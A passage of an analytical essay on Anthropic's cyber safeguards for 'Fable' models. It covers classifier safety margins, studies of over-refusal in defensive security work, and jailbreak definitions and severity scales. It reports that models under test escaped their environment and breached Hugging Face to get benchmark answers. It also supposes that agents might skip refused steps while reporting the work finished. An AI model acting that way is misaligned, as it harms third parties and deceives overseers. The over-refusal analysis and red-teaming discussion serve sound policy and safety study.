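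This is a sensible way to measure what a model adds, but it is hard for a classifier to apply. A request to check a file for vulnerabilities reads the same whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that experts have missed for 18 years, and nobody knows which it is until the search is over. The classifier can try to predict the result from the kind of software, or it can evaluate what the model has found. If it waits for the findings, it may withhold a warning about a serious flaw from the person who maintains the code.

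The rule also kept ordinary defenders from getting the findings that would make them choose Fable over a cheaper model. Whenever another company releases a stronger model, some flaws stop being high-uplift even though nobody has edited the list, so Anthropic may want to allow a request in December that it wanted to block in July.

### Why Anthropic blocks requests that are probably harmless

Classifiers sometimes block safe requests and sometimes miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that, to reduce the misses, the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign. These requests form a safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Much of the low-risk category falls inside the margin, which is why Fable 5 blocked so many requests that Anthropic did not find very worrying. Anthropic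 uses the same kind of margin in biology.

Anthropic describes the margin in words and diagrams, without putting numbers on the costs. The reasoning behind it can be written as a short calculation. Let P be the probability that a request is harmful. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning a harmful request that gets through, and let B be the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless one. Allowing the request has an expected cost of P × M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × B. Blocking is the cheaper choice when the first figure is larger than the second, which is the same as saying

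P / (1 − P) > B / M

The left side is the odds that the request is harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong block, the developer should block whenever the odds are higher than 1 to 99, which means P is above 1%. Under that assumption, it is right to block a request that is 98% likely to be harmless. The more damage a model could do, the larger M becomes and the lower the threshold falls. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users, but accepted that in order to make the model's other abilities widely available.

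Suppose, as an invented example, that a model receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. With a narrow margin, the classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones. With a wide margin, it catches 99.9% and wrongly blocks 20%. The wide margin therefore catches 9 more malicious requests and blocks 149,850 more harmless ones.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin | Difference |
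|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests stopped | 990 | 999 | 9 more |
| Malicious requests missed | 10 | 1 | 9 fewer |
| Harmless requests blocked | 49,950 | 199,800 | 149,850 more |
| Malicious share of all blocks | 1.9% | 0.5% | |

The wide margin stops 9 more malicious requests than the narrow one but blocks 149,850 more harmless ones, or 16,650 for each extra malicious request stopped. Widening the margin is worthwhile only if missing a malicious request does more than 16,650 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. If a wrong block wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, each of the 9 extra malicious requests would have to cause more than $16,650 of damage on average. The narrow margin is far easier to justify. Compared with no classifier, it blocks about 50 harmless requests for every malicious one it stops, so it is worth using if a miss does more than about 50 times as much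 harm as a wrong block.

A ratio of 16,650 is conceivable, since a serious break-in can cost a company millions of dollars. But M is an average over all the malicious requests that would get through, and many of those would come to nothing because the attacker lacks skill or the target is well protected. M also includes only the harm that the block prevents. When Fable falls back to Opus 4.8, an attacker may still get an answer, so the block prevents only the additional harm that Fable would have made possible. The fallback makes B smaller too, since most harmless users get a usable answer. Whether M or B shrinks more depends on the task. A block still prevents much of the harm from exploit development, where Opus 4.8 is far weaker, but very little from the reproduction of known flaws, where the two models score almost the same.

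The result depends heavily on how many of the requests are malicious. If 10,000 of the million were malicious, the wide margin would stop 90 more of them and block 148,500 more harmless ones, and the required ratio would drop to 1,650. If only 10 were malicious, the ratio would rise to more than 1.6 million. A margin that makes sense for the general public could therefore be too wide for a group of users with very few attackers.

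The example also treats each request as a single event, though attackers can try again. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts and the classifier judges each one independently. If it catches 99% of attempts, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If it catches 99.9%, the chance is about 10%. When attackers can retry, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% is therefore worth much more than 9 requests in a million. Real attempts are not independent, however, because a classifier that blocks one request will probably block similar ones. Later monitoring can also pick up a pattern such as a hundred blocked requests from the same account.

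Anthropic says the margin also helps against jailbreaks, because many of them get a user only slightly past the boundary. If the boundary lies well inside harmless territory, such a user reaches material that Anthropic did not much mind releasing.

At the launch in June, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes the classifiers for biology and for attempts to copy the model, and it averages over all Fable users, most of whom never ask about security. It is therefore a poor estimate of how often a security researcher would be blocked.

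In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defended the choice by arguing that users who complain about being sent back to Opus in 5% of cases are comparing Fable with an unrestricted model that Anthropic would never have released to everyone. On this view, the realistic alternative was Opus in 100% of cases. This is a good reply to anyone who would rather Fable had stayed unreleased than have it with these blocks, but it doesn't show that the margin had to be so wide, because Anthropic could have released Fable with a somewhat narrower one. Thezvi also wants the 5% to fall to 1% and then to 0.1%.

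A developer can reduce refusals of harmless requests by moving the threshold, which lets more harmful requests through, or by building a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests more accurately. In the invented example, a better classifier might stop 999 malicious requests while blocking less than a fifth of the harmless ones.

### How Fable's rules have changed

The margin initially grew when Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier, which Anthropic had trained in response to the Amazon report. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

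The main change came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the release as a response to customers' concerns as well as an improvement in the model. Anyone may now use Fable to find vulnerabilities in source code, but not to develop exploits for them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the safeguards still redirect three kinds of work to Opus models: penetration testing, exploit generation and vulnerability scanning of binaries (compiled programs).

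Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that source code and binaries are treated differently because defenders usually have the source code of the software they maintain, while attackers often have only the compiled product. Searching binaries is therefore more commonly an offensive technique. The card's permission for source code has no exception for flaws that are hard to find, so the July rule about high-uplift vulnerabilities seems no longer to apply there, even though the new model is better at security work than the old one. The new distinction has a practical advantage, because a classifier can detect whether it is given source code or a binary but cannot predict how difficult a flaw will be to find.

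Access to source code is only a rough guide to whether someone is a defender, because attackers can get source code too, and many defenders have to assess the security of products whose makers do not share it. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have legitimate reasons to look for flaws in binaries, but still blocks this work.

The change also affects tests of a repair. According to the system card, current policy permits Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities, write inputs that demonstrate them, and write fixes and the tests that verify those fixes. Under this policy, the engineer should get the image file with the long caption. The policy is harder to apply to flaws that let a website visitor run commands on a server. For these, as for nearly half of the flaws that Saebo and colleagues studied, the permitted demonstration and the forbidden exploit may be almost the same code.

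Anthropic describes the overall improvement of 60% in two ways. It says that the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives", and also that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. These are different quantities, because interventions include the blocks that Anthropic wants. The number of interventions also falls when Anthropic moves a task from the forbidden list to the permitted one, even if the classifier is no more accurate. Anthropic attributes part of the reduction to the new permission to find vulnerabilities. Some of the rest may only reverse the increase in blocks that came with the July classifier.

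There is separate evidence that the classifiers also became more accurate. For the system card, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did. In another test, of requests that Anthropic wants to stop, Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score. Both tests rely on Anthropic's own judgment of what is defensive and what is harmful. The language model in the first test may also have misjudged the same borderline sessions as the classifiers, in which case the test would not count those mistakes.

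Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5, the newest Opus model at the time. The two models blocked searches for vulnerabilities in source code about equally often, since Opus 5 already allowed anyone to do them. Anthropic said it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, and that it was still working to make the classifiers more robust and reduce their false positives.

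Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic kept the same division between Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If both statements are true, Anthropic has improved the classifier rather than only moving its threshold. The 55% cannot be added to the earlier 60%, because the November figure is for blocked requests in early tests and the September figure is for interventions per session in Claude Code.

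## What refusals cost defenders and deny attackers

Anthropic measures how often its safeguards are triggered, but that is a poor measure of how much a refusal harms the person who needed the answer. In March 2026, Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI published what they call the first systematic study of refusals in defensive security work. They used the 2,390 requests from the student cyber defence competition, so every refusal went to someone the organisers had asked to defend a system.

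### The competition study

The requests went to three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B. Each exchange consisted of one question and one answer. A program counted refusals by searching the answers for set phrases, such as statements that the model cannot help, references to company policy and warnings about misuse. It flagged 291 answers. Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

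| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| With a security keyword | 30.5% |
| Without a security keyword | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused requests 2.72 times as often when the text contained any of eleven keywords that attackers and defenders both use, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". They also refused nearly twice as often when students said they were authorised, for instance by writing that they were on the defending team. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may treat a justification as a sign that the request is sensitive, or may have learned that attackers often pose as security researchers.

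Keywords can account for only a small share of the refusals. The published rates imply that about 120 requests contained a keyword and that the models refused about 37 of them, so some 250 of the 291 refusals were of requests with none of the eleven words. The researchers also trained simple predictors to guess which requests a model had refused. Given one refused and one answered request, a predictor that used only keywords and statements of authorisation picked out the refused one 57% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. A predictor that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's overall meaning, was right 83% of the time. The models seem to have reacted to requests that resembled harmful ones as a whole, as defenders' requests often do.

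The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the keywords. Campbell and colleagues compared all requests that had a keyword with all those that did not, and the two groups probably asked for different things, although the paper describes the neutral requests as equivalent in meaning. The highest rate in the study, 50% for requests with both a keyword and a statement of authorisation, is based on about ten requests.

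The evidence about authorisation is somewhat better. The researchers had a language model remove the statements of authorisation while keeping the technical task the same, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that the statements themselves caused some refusals. However, the paper describes rewriting the refused requests. If the researchers reran only those, some would probably have got an answer the second time anyway, because a model's answers vary between runs.

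### Errors in the count

Three of the researchers checked the program by reading 200 answers. They judged 35% to be refusals, where the program had flagged 50%, and concluded that the published rates are upper bounds. That doesn't follow. They agreed with the program on 80% of the answers, which means that 65 of the 100 flagged answers were real refusals and that 5 of the 100 unflagged ones were refusals the program had missed. In the full set the program flagged only 12.2%, so the 200 answers cannot be typical of it. If the same error rates hold there, about 190 of the 291 flagged answers were refusals and the program missed roughly 105 others. The total would then be almost exactly the published one, but with a different set of answers in it. (The second number is very rough, since it comes from 5 answers.)

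These errors affect the comparison between tasks more. The program counted any answer containing "potentially malicious" or "potentially dangerous" as a refusal, but a helpful answer about hardening a server may advise the student to block potentially malicious traffic. Answers about malware are likely to contain such phrases too. The study's two highest refusal rates could therefore come partly from this counting method. The paper's text also doesn't give the number of requests for each task, and a rate of 43.8% could come from just 7 refusals in 16 requests.

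Some of the requests were also ones a developer might block on purpose. One student wanted to train a team with a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. That is a legitimate exercise, but Anthropic's July list classes password attacks as high-risk, so a model that declines may have understood the request correctly.

The study gives no data on how the refusals affected the students' work. Campbell and colleagues say in their methods that they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they do not report the result. They also collected no requests from attackers, so the study cannot show whether a model that refused the students less would have helped attackers more.

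Newer models may behave quite differently. All three models in the study are about two years old, and they wrote the refusals themselves, whereas Fable's refusals of harmless security work come mostly from separate classifiers. The finding about authorisation may be the most out of date, since it describes how particular models behaved, which later training could easily have changed.

### Complaints about Fable 5

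Practitioners' accounts are more recent than the competition study but less systematic. Katie Moussouris wrote Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* in early July 2026, just after Fable 5 returned with an additional classifier. She argues that the new safeguards slow defenders down because routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic admitted it would now block more often, are the daily work of defence. She adds that most organisations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos. She wants Anthropic to drop only the safeguards most likely to stop defenders.

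She doesn't report how many requests were blocked, and her one specific example is from biology, where a question about bee flatulence set off a filter for biological weapons. Her article is good evidence that an experienced practitioner found the blocks harmful, but it gives little indication of how common they were.

Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions does not contradict Moussouris, because it dates from the June launch, before the additional classifier, and averages over all of Fable's users. If 2% of Fable's sessions concerned security, the safeguards could interrupt every one of them and the overall average could still be below 5%. Settling the matter would require the share of defensive security sessions that Fable interrupts, which neither Moussouris nor Anthropic's average provides.

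### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented case of a refusal during a real attack comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software. The agent then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend.

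The company's staff wanted AI models to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried hosted models, which run on the developer's servers. They had to submit large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels the intruder used to control machines, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reported that the team had tried a model from a leading American AI company, which Hugging Face did not name.

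The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally expect. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attack data inside the company.

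Anthropic's July list classes both log analysis and the reverse engineering of malware as benign, regardless of who asks. By that standard the block was a false positive, whichever company made the model. Log analysis was also the only task in the competition study that no model refused. But a log full of live attack commands, unlike a routine one, contains a lot of what a classifier for attack code looks for.

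Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves, but said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It also pointed out that the attacker, unlike its own staff, had not been bound by any usage policy. At that point, nobody at the company knew which model had driven the attack.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The company had been testing their hacking ability on the ExploitGym benchmark, with refusals reduced and without the classifiers used in its public products. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's test environment to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them.

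The case is still strong evidence that safeguards can block urgent defensive work, but it is weak evidence that criminals have equally good models without safeguards. The models in the attack belonged to a frontier developer, which had loosened the refusals itself, and no criminal could have rented them in that state. If anything, the attack gives an idea of what such models can do once the safeguards are off.

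It is also uncertain how much the refusal hindered Hugging Face, because the company does not say how long its staff spent on the blocked requests. They did finish the analysis, but few victims of an attack are as well equipped, since running open-weight models is part of Hugging Face's business. A hospital or a town council would probably have had neither the hardware nor the expertise to set up the model over a weekend.

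### The argument that refusals favour attackers

Campbell and colleagues and Moussouris all argue that refusals do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker refused by one model can switch to a tool that does not refuse. A defender often can't, because the organisations that do defensive work rely on commercial models with safeguards. Defenders also repair the flaws they find, so refusing to help one leaves a flaw in place for an attacker to discover later. If all of this is true, refusals barely hinder attackers while doing defenders a great deal of harm.

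Campbell and colleagues expect the difference to grow as defenders hand work over to AI agents. A person whose request is refused can ask a colleague or do the job by hand, but an agent cleaning up after an intrusion may skip the step and report that it has finished, leaving the system exposed. They did not test this, but the risk is plausible for any defender who automates incident response with a hosted model.

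### What attackers can use instead

Attackers have alternatives to models that refuse, at least for ordinary attacks. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes its officials as saying that attackers take AI frameworks written for authorised testing and combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models without the developer's consent. Johnson also reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Some use older open models with safeguards that are easy to overcome, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent with very basic instructions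 found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

Refusals by Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol do nothing to stop attacks like that one. But the NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new, and that the tools gave attackers no ability the typical attacker could not already get (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The tools make attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. The victims were mostly organisations that had not installed old patches or had left a key exposed.

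Finding unknown flaws and building exploits for them is much harder, and the choice of model matters a lot there. Mythos 5 turned Firefox crashes into working exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8, which had been a strong model a few months earlier. An attacker who needs that ability and has only an older open model is at a significant disadvantage, but the gap is closing. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading American ones, and that underground markets were selling jailbroken and custom models.

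Some attackers also keep using hosted models when they have alternatives. The illegal resale of access is a sign of this, since buyers would have little reason to pay for a restricted model if a free one worked as well. A reseller can hide who the buyer is, but the developer's classifiers normally still check what the buyer asks for. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in a summary of Anthropic's first year of misuse reports, writes that the evidence is consistent with AI letting unskilled attackers work at the level of far more capable ones. Those attackers were using Claude. The firm adds that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that the most capable attackers may avoid them to escape monitoring, so the data cannot show how many have already moved to other models.

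The claim that attackers have substitutes therefore holds for the attacks that organisations most often face, but is much weaker for the most advanced work. It is a good reason not to block tasks that any open model can do, though it gives little reason to release exploit-development capabilities at the level of Mythos.

### How far defenders depend on hosted models

Defenders can switch to the same open models as attackers, as Hugging Face did, but they face restrictions that criminals ignore. A bank may forbid its staff to put customer data into a model it has not approved, or to use a Chinese model at all. Smaller organisations may not have the hardware to run an open model. Defenders' dependence on models that may refuse their requests therefore varies, and it is greatest during an incident, when there is no time to buy machines or get approval.

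The contrast with Chinese models has also become a political argument. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in response to the Hugging Face case that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones readily handle. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he cited Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on them. If that is accurate, the refusals protected no one in those cases, and the defender got the repairs anyway. The loss fell mainly on the American companies, which was Sacks's concern.

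Refusals are only one reason defenders get less out of AI. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, because automated defences are not mature enough to rely on (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Even with a model that never refused, an attacker's agent could fail on nine companies and profit from the tenth, while a defender's agent that made one bad change might shut down the service it was supposed to protect. Johnson mentions recent outages in the United States that seem to have come partly from the rush to patch flaws found by AI.

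### The backlog of unfixed flaws

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that defenders repair what they find. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes VulnCheck's November review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, VulnCheck counted 5,276 flaws. Of these, 217 were marked "fixed", 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, and Anthropic had yet to report the remaining 193.

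By VulnCheck's count, about 4% of the reported flaws had a fix. Anthropic's figure for the same date, 629 patched flaws, gives about 12%. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the counts differ because VulnCheck counted ledger entries marked "fixed", while Anthropic included every flaw for which maintainers had released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of how many flaws are gone. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so has an interest in the question, but even Anthropic's figure is low.

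Some of the delay arises because many of the flaws were recorded recently. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that the ledger grew from 2,736 entries on 8 September to 7,349 on 2 November, so most entries were less than two months old. But even if every flaw marked as fixed in November had already been in the ledger in September, only 8% of the September entries would have had a fix. VulnCheck recorded 15 new fixes in those eight weeks, while the number of duplicates rose from 2 to about 1,670. VulnCheck treats this increase as a failure, but some of the duplicates may be flaws that other people found and fixed while the reports waited, as VulnCheck had predicted.

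The backlog starts before findings reach maintainers. By 2 November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 reviewed findings on to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known, and the company says it lacked the capacity to pass on many others. It therefore began sending unreviewed findings to projects that agreed to take them, which leaves the checking to their maintainers.

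Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data transfer tool used by many programs, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that were public by early November, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and had yet to assess nine. The outside firms confirmed a far higher share, 94%, but they reviewed only about a sixth of all the findings, and they count a real bug as valid even if its maintainer sees no need to fix it. Radare2's maintainer also had a better experience than Stenberg, finding no mistakes in 372 reports. Cornelißen adds that since late October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because so many were arriving.

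These figures describe open-source software, where the person who finds a flaw usually cannot repair it for everyone. Companies that search their own products can fix the flaws they find. Cornelißen notes that flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software never appear in Anthropic's ledger. Mozilla fixed all 271 Firefox vulnerabilities it credited to Mythos Preview in a single release. The claim that defenders repair what they find is therefore fairly accurate for organisations with their own code and paid engineers, but much less accurate for volunteers who receive hundreds of reports from outside.

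Better access to models would not clear the backlog by itself. Mierczuk and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 rarely produced a complete patch, even with the looser safeguards that approved security professionals get. The patches failed because of the models' mistakes, and the researchers concluded that skilled engineers still have to supervise the work.

Refusals therefore differ greatly in how much they harm defenders. If a model declines to look for another minor bug in a project that already has 300 open reports, the project loses very little for now. Refusing to repair one of those bugs, or to test the repair, does more harm because it slows the step where work is piling up. A victim who can't get help reading the log of an ongoing attack may lose data while looking for another model. Attackers have made little use of the flaws that Claude found. VulnCheck attributes 442 CVE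 entries to Anthropic and knows of only two that anyone has exploited.

### Whether restriction buys time

Supporters of restricting access can accept much of this and still defend the restrictions as a way to gain time. At any given time, the best hosted models can do things that the models available to attackers cannot. If developers limit those abilities to approved defenders, the defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. This head start depends on refusing the general public, and it is useful even if attackers eventually catch up, provided that fewer flaws are left when they do. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing on this reasoning.

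Some evidence suggests that the head start was real. Axios listed restricted access among the barriers that had kept cybercriminals from adopting AI, along with high costs and little incentive to change their methods. In September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, while nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC warned of such a rise two months later. This timing fits the argument but doesn't prove that restricting access caused the delay. Criminals may have been slow to change methods that still worked, and the attacks in the NCSC's warning exploited old weaknesses that earlier models could also find.

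The value of the time depends on what defenders do with it. If maintainers patched the 629 flaws in the seven months after Glasswing began, they fixed about 90 a month. At that rate, they would need roughly four years to patch the other 4,458 flaws already reported to them, not counting new ones. Maintainers presumably fix serious flaws first, and they may get faster as models write better patches. Still, few people expect open models to take four years to catch up.

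Moussouris argues that restriction does not help at all, because software bugs make the models dangerous and those bugs remain when a model refuses to look for them. She compares the present safeguards to the American rules of the 1990s that treated strong encryption as a munition. Because of those rules, browsers shipped with weak encryption, which made it easy for criminals to steal data. The comparison fits refusals to repair or debug code, which leave software weaker than it could have been. It fits refusals to develop exploits less well, because a company can protect its product without everyone having a model that writes attacks on it.

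The argument from time therefore supports some refusals and counts against others. It favours refusing to generate exploits, because the strongest models are far better at this than those attackers can get, and most maintainers lose little from the refusal. It also favours helping as many people as possible to repair flaws, analyse intrusions and install updates, since a head start that only a few hundred approved organisations can use will leave most software no safer. Anthropic moved in this direction in September by allowing everyone to search source code with Fable 5.1 while still blocking exploit development. No developer can extend the head start by making its own classifiers stricter, because the head start ends when somebody else releases a comparable model without effective safeguards.

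## What counts as a jailbreak, and how serious one is

Restricting a model delays attackers only until they can get past its safeguards. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting the model that gets past them, but people disagree about which cases count, and can disagree even when they agree on what the model wrote. Shortly after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. In a statement that month, Anthropic said that the potential jailbreaks it knew of had produced either "entirely benign responses" or minor findings that gave users nothing specific to Mythos.

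### Definitions by effect and by conduct

Under a definition based on effect, any prompting that gets past a safeguard is a jailbreak. Anthropic comes close to this view when it describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. A definition based on conduct also requires the user to deceive the model or want something the rules forbid. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes extra text that a user adds to a forbidden request to "trick the system". MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, which introduces a jailbreak benchmark, refers to "deliberate efforts by users to bypass safety guardrails", which would exclude accidental jailbreaks.

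A truthful defensive request can be a jailbreak by effect but not by conduct. Suppose a maintainer asks Fable to check their own code. The request falls inside the safety margin, so the classifier should block it, but it gets through. This is a jailbreak by effect because Fable did something its safeguards were set to prevent. It isn't one by conduct because the maintainer deceived nobody and only wanted to repair the code.

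Four other cases are harder for one definition or the other.

| Case | Jailbreak by effect? | Jailbreak by conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier wrongly blocks a permitted task, and the user succeeds by truthfully restating the request | Only if overcoming a mistaken block counts | No |
| A user openly asks for a forbidden task, and the model does it | Yes | Depends on whether the task or the user's purpose has to break the rules |
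| A user falsely claims authority, and the model complies | Yes | Yes |
| A tester gets past a safeguard with the developer's consent, in order to report it | Yes | Depends on whether deceiving the model counts when its developer has agreed |

Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks a request to repair a known vulnerability, which Anthropic lists as benign, then allows the request when the user restates it. The user has technically got past the classifier, but Anthropic never meant to stop this work, and allowing it was correct. A developer that counted such cases as jailbreaks would have a reason to train its classifier to block honest explanations too. Defining a jailbreak by its effect therefore makes sense only if getting past a safeguard means getting something the developer meant to block. That can be hard to determine, because the safety margin deliberately blocks some work that Anthropic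 would prefer to allow.

If a penetration tester openly asks Fable for an exploit and Fable writes it, that is a jailbreak under the definition by effect, even though the tester did nothing clever. Anthropic's word "unusual" would exclude this case and make it an ordinary miss by the classifier. Under the definition by conduct, the answer depends on what "forbidden" refers to, because Anthropic forbids the task on Fable but the tester's purpose is lawful and they hid nothing. If Fable refuses, there is no jailbreak under either definition.

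Both definitions cover a successful false claim of authority, such as an attacker posing as a security tester. If the claim were true, the same words could produce the same exploit, but the user would not have deceived the model, which matters under the definition by conduct. A developer who reads the exchange afterwards can see what the model wrote, but not whether the user had a signed contract. The definition by conduct therefore depends on facts that the model also cannot check when it decides whether to answer.

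An authorised tester may constantly deceive a model while being open with its developer. Defining a jailbreak by its effect means this can still count as one. If a permitted purpose ruled it out, nobody could claim the rewards developers offer for jailbreaks. Defining jailbreaks by effect is also better for grading a technique, because the technique is equally dangerous whoever discovers it. Conduct matters more when a developer is deciding whether to close someone's account.

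*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), written for Scale AI, advises testers to score what the user asked for separately from what the model gave back. It also counts the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure and recommends that everyone agree on what a violation is before testing starts.

### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

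A jailbreak defined by its effect can be anything from one that produces a harmless answer inside the safety margin to one that defeats all the safeguards. Anthropic therefore sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks behaviour inside the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous behaviour just beyond it, but not the behaviour that Anthropic mainly wants to stop. At the end of June, Anthropic classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor, including the one that Amazon's researchers had found.

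A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic considers these typically low to moderate in severity, because an attack often takes several steps and a narrow technique may help with only one of them. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so it is more likely to help with every step.

There is still no agreement on how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as "universal". Anthropic (2025), announcing a bounty for jailbreaks in biology and related fields, defined a universal jailbreak as one that consistently gets past Claude's safety measures across many topics. For CNAS, the same added text must work on many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. A technique that opened all of Fable's blocked security work but nothing in biology would unblock an entire class of behaviour, but it would fall only in the middle of CNAS's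 range, below techniques that work across several fields. Anthropic and its partners are trying to agree on a standard definition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

Researchers have found universal jailbreaks in leading models. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing in April 2026. On 30 June Anthropic said nobody had discovered one for Fable 5. In July FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of breaking each of the other two, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at less than $300.

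Five days after that result came out, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so the paper is unlikely to have been an attempt to discredit the test. A model that resists jailbreaks in a test has withstood one group's methods and budget, and other people may try different methods or spend more.

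Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security practitioners, describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't show that a successful prompt is easy to find. CNAS reports that in January 2026 testers spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on one of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did find narrower ones. If some jailbreaks are inevitable, developers need a way to decide which ones are urgent.

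### The draft severity scale of July 2026

Software security uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no equivalent, so developers had no agreed way to decide which to fix first, and governments had no agreed way to decide when to step in. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes.

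| Axis | What it measures | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | Output at an expert's level, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
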